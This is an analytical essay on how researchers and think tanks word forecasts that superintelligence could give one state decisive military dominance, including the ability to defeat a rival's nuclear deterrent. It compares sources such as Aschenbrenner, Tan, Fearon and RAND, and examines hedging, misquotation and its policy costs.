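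The Gulf War is good evidence for what technology can do to a conventional army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition triumphed, losing about one tank for every hundred it destroyed, but a missile shield that lets through one warhead in a hundred may be a disaster. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he writes, the defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles, which means three got through.

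He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many "frictions" could slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage wouldn't require anything godlike. He also takes China seriously as a competitor and explains how it could build more power plants than the United States and steal American algorithms. But in his passage on nuclear weapons, he doesn't consider what China could do to protect its missiles.

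### Conquistadors

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed deterrence by sabotage. In its best-known line, they write that if only one country had superintelligence, it "might be" as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

The comparison with Cortés is weaker than it sounds. He had tens of thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, and he still needed two years to take the Aztec capital. The Aztecs also had no means of attacking Spain.

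The passage around that line is more careful, and it distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly", which most writing on the subject does not. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might gain this dominance from a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from better drones. A state with a strategic monopoly would also be safe from nuclear retaliation, perhaps because it could see submarines through a "transparent ocean", find every mobile launcher or shoot down whatever its rival fired. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduce all of these possibilities with "may", "could" or "might".

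They are less careful in their executive summary, where they write that a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI "poses a direct threat to the survival of its peers". They explain only later that this claim depends on weapons that may not be possible.

Six months later, Eric Schmidt also signed the more modest SCSP letter, which said that many innovations no longer bring lasting advantages. The two statements are compatible if superintelligence is an exception, since *Superintelligence Strategy* describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation.

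### A model that assumes domination

The most categorical wording comes from an economic modeling paper. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), finance academic David Tan writes that AGI "will result in absolute domination" of whoever comes second. He uses "AGI" for a system that far surpasses people, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

In his model, two countries race to deploy AGI, which is worth V. With probability π the system does what its developers intended. The leader then gets most of the value, and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The leader also pays a development cost I. The expected payoffs are:

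- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and the condition becomes V > I / ((1 − 2S)π). Even a terrible disaster gives neither country a reason to hold back, because waiting offers no protection from it. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which both countries race even though the leader expects to end up worse off.

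The model represents the claim about domination by assuming that S, the follower's share of the value, is close to zero. Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is one half. If S is zero, the countries start to race when V passes 20, but leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 120. The range between these thresholds is the suicide region. It runs from 100 to 200 if S is 40 percent, and disappears only when S reaches about 45 percent. So Tan's warning doesn't require absolute domination, but it does require a very uneven prize.

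Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike. In the AGI race, he says, the country that falls behind has no credible second strike. Fearon disputes this point, and Tan doesn't explain how AGI would remove that country's warheads. If it kept them, a leading country that tried to end its sovereignty would be back in a nuclear standoff.

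Tan's wording also becomes more certain over the course of the paper. He introduces the follower's near-zero payoff while justifying the model's assumptions, and supports it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on superintelligence. When he later compares the race with a nuclear standoff, he describes that payoff as already "established".

### Two more conditional texts

Pimpale's June 2026 essay describes much the same outcome as Aschenbrenner but mostly uses "could". It is also more specific about what an attacker would have to do. The attacker must keep the rival from launching when its sensors detect the attack, sink its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. The attacker's leaders must also overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

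This last requirement gets little attention elsewhere. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. He considers that toll within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. The argument is disturbing because making a strike less deadly could also make it more likely.

He also gives the defender three options: build more weapons and keep them on higher alert, sabotage the leader's AI, or negotiate a treaty. He expects the larger, more alert arsenal to become too expensive, sabotage to work only if it comes early, and negotiations to fail because the leader has no reason to sign.

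Pimpale assumes less capable AI than Aschenbrenner does. The systems in Pimpale's longer essay can do most programming and routine office work but aren't necessarily superintelligent. However, his scenario requires an enormous building programme, which gives the rival more to notice.

OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) is the most conditional of the AI-community texts. Pruet and colleagues introduce their example of submarines losing their hiding places with "consider a world in which", and say they avoid predictions about timelines or what AI will eventually be able to do. They do suggest how submarines could be detected. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they need intense cooling. AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would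 be easier to use at sea, though Pruet and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Their uncertainty partly reflects whom they asked. They interviewed senior people in national security, including RAND's president, an SCSP adviser, Richard Danzig, Colin Kahl and Michael Horowitz, and none was confident they could predict the future. Danzig compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone offered a feast while his jaw is wired shut.

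### Ten texts on the same points

The table compares these five texts with five from defence research organisations. The selection favours texts that make or reject a strong claim, so it can't show how common either kind is.

| Text | Wording | What AI would defeat | Mechanism | Rival's countermeasures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | "would" in the heading, "seems likely" below it | Nuclear arsenal | Sensors, tiny drones, mass-produced interceptors | None to protect nuclear forces | A lead of one to three years, or perhaps months |
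| *Superintelligence Strategy* | "could", "might" | Infrastructure and conventional forces, or also the nuclear arsenal | Cyberweapons and drones, or submarine tracking and missile defence | Sabotage of the leader's AI | Sole possession of superintelligence |
| Tan | "will" | The rival's sovereignty | Self-improving AI, with no military details | None after the leader succeeds | The leader can control its AGI |
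| Pimpale | "could" | Nuclear arsenal | Cheaper satellites, underwater drones and interceptors | More weapons, higher alert, sabotage, treaties | A large AI lead and a tenfold fall in costs |
| Pruet and colleagues | "consider a world" | Submarines' ability to hide | Faster progress in undersea sensing | None for submarines | AI speeds up sensing research tenfold |
| Mitre, RAND | "might" | Cyber forces | Finding and exploiting software flaws | None | A sudden breakthrough |
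| Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues | "not likely" | Not the nuclear arsenal | Considers first strikes, cyberattacks and missile defence | Isolated networks, decoys, new places to hide weapons | Threatened countries adapt |
| Stokes, CNAS (2026) | "would not automatically" | No particular force | Growth, information, military uses | Copying, sabotage | AGI does valuable tasks at an acceptable cost |
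| Drexel, *Promethean Rivalry* | "promises" | No particular force | AI throughout the armed forces | Rivals adapt AI tools | Steady progress over years |
| SCSP's AGI memo | "can secure" | No particular force | Parallel AGI programmes | Copying and theft | Money and government organisation |

Among the AI-community writers, Aschenbrenner says that AI would probably disarm a nuclear power, and Tan's claim implies that it will. None of the five defence texts goes that far. Only one of them, Fearon's, examines a nuclear first strike in detail, and it concludes that such a strike probably wouldn't work.

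But some think-tank writing is confident too. SCSP's promise of dominance for the next century is as confident as anything in *Situational Awareness*, and Drexel writes that AI will change war more fundamentally than nuclear weapons have. Neither says which of China's forces AI would defeat, and that vagueness makes their claims easier to defend. Mitre uses "might" but makes a fairly specific claim about cyber forces.

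More confident claims don't come with more detail either. Tan uses the strongest verb but describes no weapon, while Pimpale uses a weaker one and goes through the attack requirement by requirement, so a critic can at least check what he says about sensors and costs.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its verbs. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country will get a two-year lead in superintelligence, and an 80 percent chance that such a lead would bring dominance. She could fairly write that the lead "would probably be decisive", even though she puts the overall chance of dominance by this route at 24 percent. Another analyst with the same overall estimate could fairly write that AI "might" bring dominance, and would sound far less alarmed.

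Some of the disagreement also arises because the sources describe different levels of AI. CNAS is writing about human-level AGI, and Aschenbrenner about a billion AI scientists who are all smarter than any human, so someone could accept both claims. They would still have to estimate how long the world would spend between the two stages and what rivals could do in that time.

### Sceptics inside the AI community

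Some AI-community writers hold views on nuclear weapons close to Fearon's. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists reasons why China might or might not expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. One reason it might not is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. He considers a milder version of Aschenbrenner's idea, in which tiny drones set off small explosions to jam missile launchers. He thinks the drones would probably miss some launchers, and that dozens of warheads might remain.

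Delaney also thinks it about 70 percent likely that China would expect to be disempowered. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives his overall figure of about 25 percent. These figures estimate what governments would believe and do, but they are easy to misquote as the chance that a disarming strike would succeed.

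*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, is bolder about technology. It predicts that the United States will use superintelligence for military research and probably jump years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals, but it still treats a decisive advantage as conditional. It says that nuclear rivals have so far had time to protect their ability to retaliate because technology advanced slowly, and that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had had long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

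The AI community also publishes outside sceptics. Lalwani and Winter-Levy made their case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people worried about risks from AI. Luisa Rodriguez summarised the interview, including their doubts about a first strike, for a forum with many of the same readers.

People and ideas move in the other direction too. Pimpale used to evaluate AI models and now works at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, which republished his essay as commentary. Tan presented his model at RAND's AGI centre and thanks Joel Predd, who helped write the paper on wonder weapons, for comments. Whether a text comes from the AI community or a think tank is therefore a poor predictor of what it will claim.

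### How a "might" gets lost

Writers often state a claim more firmly than the source they cite. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country with superintelligence gains overwhelming power. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of AI. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but doesn't overturn the international order.

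The list illustrating the dominance doctrine contains seven capabilities "as described in" two sources, RAND's paper on the five hard problems and *Situational Awareness*. Five are new weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, automated industry and fog-of-war machines. The other two show the problems that can arise when a single list has two sources.

One item is a defence against weapons of mass destruction that would undermine mutual assured destruction. Its footnote cites only Situational Awareness, which does make the claim, but a reader who skips the footnotes will probably assume that RAND makes it too. Mitre's Senate testimony, which he drew from the RAND paper, contains nothing about missile defence.

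Amadori and colleagues' other example is advanced cyberwarfare, "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities". In Mitre's testimony, a cyberattack completely disables "a retaliatory cyberstrike". Amadori and colleagues keep a hedge but broaden the target. A country that can't retaliate with a cyberstrike still has its missiles, but "retaliatory capabilities" may include those too. RAND's own summary makes this misreading easier because it stops at "splendid first cyber strike".

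Amadori and colleagues are more confident than Aschenbrenner, whom they cite. They say that the leading superpower "will gain the ability" to neutralise its adversaries cheaply and quickly. A footnote quotes his heading about nuclear deterrents and his line that it would be "no contest", but an ellipsis between them replaces the sentence that begins "it seems likely". Another footnote quotes the Conquistador line with its "might" intact, so a careful reader can see that the source is more tentative than the sentence it supports.

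Their claim that even a small lead in automated AI research would become insurmountable is also stronger than three of the four quotations they use to support it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that a lead "could" become durable. Aschenbrenner calls it "plausible" that a lead of months would be decisive. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also uses "plausible", after setting out the assumptions behind the idea. Only Anthropic, in a pitch to investors, predicts that the leaders "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

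Amadori and colleagues describe a doctrine and use phrases such as "in this hypothesis", and they acknowledge in their abstract that many experts hedge between doctrines. But a doctrine built from the strongest reading of each source may be one that few of the cited writers hold.

Tan also wrongly cites Aschenbrenner as an example of the view that America mustn't test rigorously for safety because doing so would slow it down in the race with China. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to have a comfortable lead partly so that it could use some of it, perhaps six months, to check that its systems were safe.

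Sceptical claims also lose their hedges when others summarise them. Fearon wrote "not likely", but RAND's editors wrote "insurmountable obstacles" when they introduced his essay. Sometimes a citation adds a hedge. Pruet and colleagues write that *Situational Awareness* examined how rapid progress "could" give a country with a small lead a decisive advantage, which is milder than most of what Aschenbrenner wrote.

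Readers could make the same mistake with a phrase in RAND's recent work. Frelinger and Mueller write about a race driven by expectations that the first country with AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. They are describing a belief they consider dangerous, but quoting only the second half of the sentence could make it look like a RAND forecast.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point defines a wonder weapon much more broadly than Mitre's cyber example does. It describes something that could get past cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and generally outperform "any enemy system", and the Conquistador line comes right after this description. The article calls such a weapon "certainly possible" but then argues that superintelligence would speed up the contest between hiding and finding without ending it. For example, underwater drones could imitate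 a missile submarine's signature and lead hunters away from the real one. A writer looking for support could quote only the first half of that argument.

The Modern War Institute article also advises American officials to tone down sweeping claims about AI "Wunderwaffen", because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China. Officials can't control how others cite their speeches, however. A Chinese analyst who read only the list in *The three main doctrines* could easily conclude that RAND had described an American AI able to disable China's nuclear retaliation, although Mitre told the Senate only that an AI might disable a cyberstrike.

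## Does the caution reflect better evidence?

Defence researchers may write more cautiously about AGI than people close to AI companies because they know more about nuclear forces. They may also expect less of AI, or work for institutions that reward careful wording. Their caution deserves more trust if it comes from expert knowledge than if it is just a habit of wording.

### Nuclear knowledge and expectations of AI

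Nuclear knowledge explains much of the disagreement between Fearon and Aschenbrenner. Fearon goes through the ways a threatened country could protect its weapons, which Aschenbrenner hardly considers. But it explains much less about the other texts. Mitre's testimony is cautious but doesn't analyse nuclear forces, while Pimpale examines a first strike in detail and still thinks AI could make one work. Nuclear specialists aren't always the sceptics either. In RAND's 2017 workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces.

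Cold War experience could even mislead. Fearon expects threatened countries to take countermeasures partly because they did so in the past, but back then they usually had years to do it. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page lists an essay titled "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI".

Different expectations of AI explain more of the gap. According to Think Tank Weekly, a RAND report on forecasting AGI found that several independent methods point to an earlier arrival than once expected, with many forecasts in the 2030s. Experts with the same information still disagree about whether larger versions of today's systems would be enough for AGI, how quickly new capabilities would spread through the economy, and how much AI would speed up AI research. None of these questions is about nuclear weapons, so two people with the same knowledge of submarines could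 still disagree about AGI.

Fearon is an exception because he means his argument to cover superintelligence too. Convincing him that AI will be more capable would not be enough to change his mind.

### Fearon's Calvinball objection

Fearon's comparison with Calvinball, a game whose players make up the rules as they go, comes from his essay for Kreps and colleagues. In it he imagines a debate with an opponent who keeps giving AGI new powers. When the opponent says AGI could build a perfect missile shield, Fearon answers that a rival could smuggle bombs in. When the opponent says AGI could also detect every smuggler, Fearon replies, "That would really be something."

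His serious point is that if no defence could work because AGI may do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. CNAS makes a milder complaint in its 2026 report, that the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

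This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner, who attributes enormous powers to superintelligence and wants America to win the race for it. It is weaker against people who accept something close to Fearon's supposedly absurd conclusion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could make humanity lose control of its own future. They want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race, though they don't propose force.

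Fearon proposes starting from what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. It also could not predict next week's lottery numbers, or whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, because nobody could collect enough information.

Fearon's most unusual limit concerns group decisions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three officials are choosing between weapons A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each weapon loses to another by two votes to one, so no amount of intelligence can find a majority favourite. Fearon expects even a brilliant AGI design for drone swarms to meet conflicts like this, because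 factories and armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions before they could use it.

But one of Arrow's conditions is that no single person dictates the result. A government that let one leader, or one AI system, make all the decisions about a weapon would avoid the problem. It could decide quickly, though its decisions might be worse.

The main reply to Fearon is that people can't list in advance what a much more capable mind would find. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait across the island of South Georgia, and by 2018 surveyors could find no rats or mice there. The rats could not have anticipated helicopters. But the work took years, people have never cleared mice from a continent, and the rats had no way to retaliate. The reply shows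 that there may be methods nobody has thought of, but not that one of them would find every submarine. A threatened country with its own AI might also find new defences.

Fearon himself sometimes argues from what he can imagine. He writes that he "cannot see how" AGI could reliably estimate the odds of a disarming strike, and he is confident in secure radio links for similar reasons. These are informed guesses, and a more capable system could prove them wrong. His argument about a general who tosses a coin in private is stronger, because he identifies the information the AGI would lack. A list of things AGI couldn't do would be more useful if it separated proven limits from expert opinion.

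### What would change their minds?

If nobody can test a disarming strike, an attacker has good reason to hesitate, but no peacetime test can prove Fearon wrong. Aschenbrenner's claim is just as hard to refute, because whenever an AI system fails to find a submarine, he can say that a better one would succeed. Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", so there may be no clear moment for settling the dispute.

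Smaller tests could still provide evidence for either side. A government could give one team trucks, decoys and an older AI model, and have another team search for the trucks using satellites and the best model available. Fearon and Geist would have reason to be less confident if the searchers kept finding every truck, as would Aschenbrenner if the hiders kept winning. But even 100 exercises without a missed truck would not rule out a 3 percent chance of a miss in each one, because a run that good would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100). A real rival would also use tricks that the exercises had not included.

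Governments could also measure how long it takes to turn an AI-generated design into a working military unit. If that fell from years to months, Fearon's and Stokes's arguments about factories and organisations would be much weaker. RAND's forecasting report similarly recommends that officials prepare policies for signs they can observe in each field rather than rely on a predicted date for AGI. Choosing the signs would be difficult because current assessments of AI capability are, according to Rendall and colleagues, imprecise and often wrong.

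The evidence on capability so far favours the people who expected rapid progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page describes the best systems as "on the verge" of surpassing human experts in mathematics, coding and science. Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 went beyond that. Doubt about whether AGI is possible, as in CNAS's commentary in The Dispatch (2025), is now a much weaker reason for caution than it was a year ago, but doubt about its effects remains reasonable.

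None of this shows that AI could disarm China. An AI system can try thousands of wrong proofs with little harm, and a mathematician or a computer can check the one that seems to work. An attacker gets one attempt, can't check the plan beforehand, and may lose cities if it fails. Still, the progress of 2026 should make everyone less confident about what AI can't do, especially where the only evidence is that experts can't see how it would be done.

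### Money, careers and careful wording

Institutions have their own reasons to sound cautious or confident. RAND advises governments of both parties, so predicting without support that something will happen could damage its credibility, while saying that it might happen is easy to defend. AI companies have a reason to sound confident because, as Mueller noted, they want to impress investors.

SCSP's confidence seems to come from a general belief about technology. In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored interview, its chief executive says that "this decade will set the foundations for the rest of this century". An organisation that already believes this could promise a century of dominance without analysing Chinese missiles.

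These differences don't neatly separate defence institutions from the AI community, because the two overlap so much. Eric Schmidt co-founded SCSP and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, so he helped produce some of the most confident writing on both sides. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he wrote for the RAND and Perry World House collection. SCSP's AGI memo (2025) cites an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a paper on levels of AGI by researchers at Google DeepMind. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting between two members of Congress and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and industry.

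Some of the same donors support both AI safety research and think-tank work on AGI. RAND lists Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge as donors to its AGI initiative. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds CNAS's project on AI security and stability, and Founders Pledge supported a CNAS report on AI in November 2025, according to CNAS.

RAND repeats in a later report on AGI that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Fearon's essay is some evidence for this. Donors who worry about advanced AI helped fund the initiative that commissioned it, yet Fearon argues that one of the most feared military effects of AGI is unlikely. However, Fearon also warns that AGI could help terrorists make biological weapons, a danger that many of the same donors take seriously.

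RAND's statement covers its findings but not its choice of subjects. A donor can fully respect researchers' independence and still increase the number of papers on AGI by funding a centre that studies it. So the AGI projects started at several think tanks are weak evidence that AGI is close or would be decisive.

### The cost of "might"

Mitre wrote that AGI "might" produce a wonder weapon. That word fits both a 1 percent chance and a 60 percent chance, but a government should respond differently to each.

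Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival disarmed it. It could do nothing, or spend 2 on dispersing its missiles and halve the danger. Or it could sabotage the rival's AI project, which would remove the danger but bring an expected loss of 20 from retaliation and the risk of war. The table shows each option's total expected loss at three probabilities that the rival will get the weapon and use it.

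| Policy | 1% | 10% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Disperse missiles | 2.5 | 7 | 32 |
| Sabotage the rival's project | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, doing nothing is best below 4 percent, dispersal between 4 and 36 percent, and sabotage above 36 percent. If an analyst means 1 percent and an official hears 60 percent, the official will order the sabotage, and the expected loss will be 20 instead of 1. If the official hears 1 percent when the analyst means 60 percent, the official will do nothing, and the expected loss will be 60 instead of 20.

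A country considering a first strike also needs to estimate its chance of success. Tan calculates how much a successful strike must be worth to justify the attempt as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of success, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike. If D is 100 and I is 10, success must be worth about 83 when its chance is 60 percent, but 10,900 when its chance is 1 percent. The claim that "AGI might allow a disarming strike" is consistent with both probabilities, so readers can't tell from it whether a sane leader would be tempted to strike.

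Analysts could give a rough estimate even where a precise figure would suggest knowledge they don't have. In this example, "somewhere between 5 and 30 percent" would be enough to choose dispersal. That range would also be much easier to criticise than "might", which may be one reason analysts avoid such estimates.

Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, rather than being weighed against ordinary harms. A government should pursue its country's interests only within those limits. This would rule out sabotage that was likely to start a nuclear war, however large the expected benefit. But almost any policy towards a nuclear rival carries some risk of catastrophe, so a government would still have to estimate roughly how likely a catastrophe was and decide how much risk was too much.

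### Agreeing without settling the argument

People who disagree about the probability can still agree on what to do. In the example, someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent would both disperse the missiles. Frelinger and Mueller use similar reasoning to recommend measures that would help whatever course AGI takes.

*Finding Common Ground in AI Strategy Debates* applies this approach to the polarised debate over AI strategy in general. Predd and colleagues argue that humanity needs two things that depend on each other to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI without losing meaningful control over their lives, and rival states must keep relations stable enough to make that possible. Predd helped to introduce the idea of wonder weapons, while Geist, a co-author, doubts that AI could find all of a rival's missiles, but they were able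 to agree on these aims without settling whether it could.

Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version of the paper, and its editors highlighted a passage in which Predd and colleagues say the two countries share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A disarming strike would create such a future for the country that suffered it.

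A shared aim helps less when estimates differ widely. A leader who thinks a rival has a 60 percent chance of getting a disarming weapon may agree that stability matters and still order sabotage. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* page says its AGI centre wants to move beyond "definitional disagreements" to real-world implications. That would help where people disagree only about words, but how capable a system must be to count as AGI also affects how long a threatened country would have to protect its missiles.
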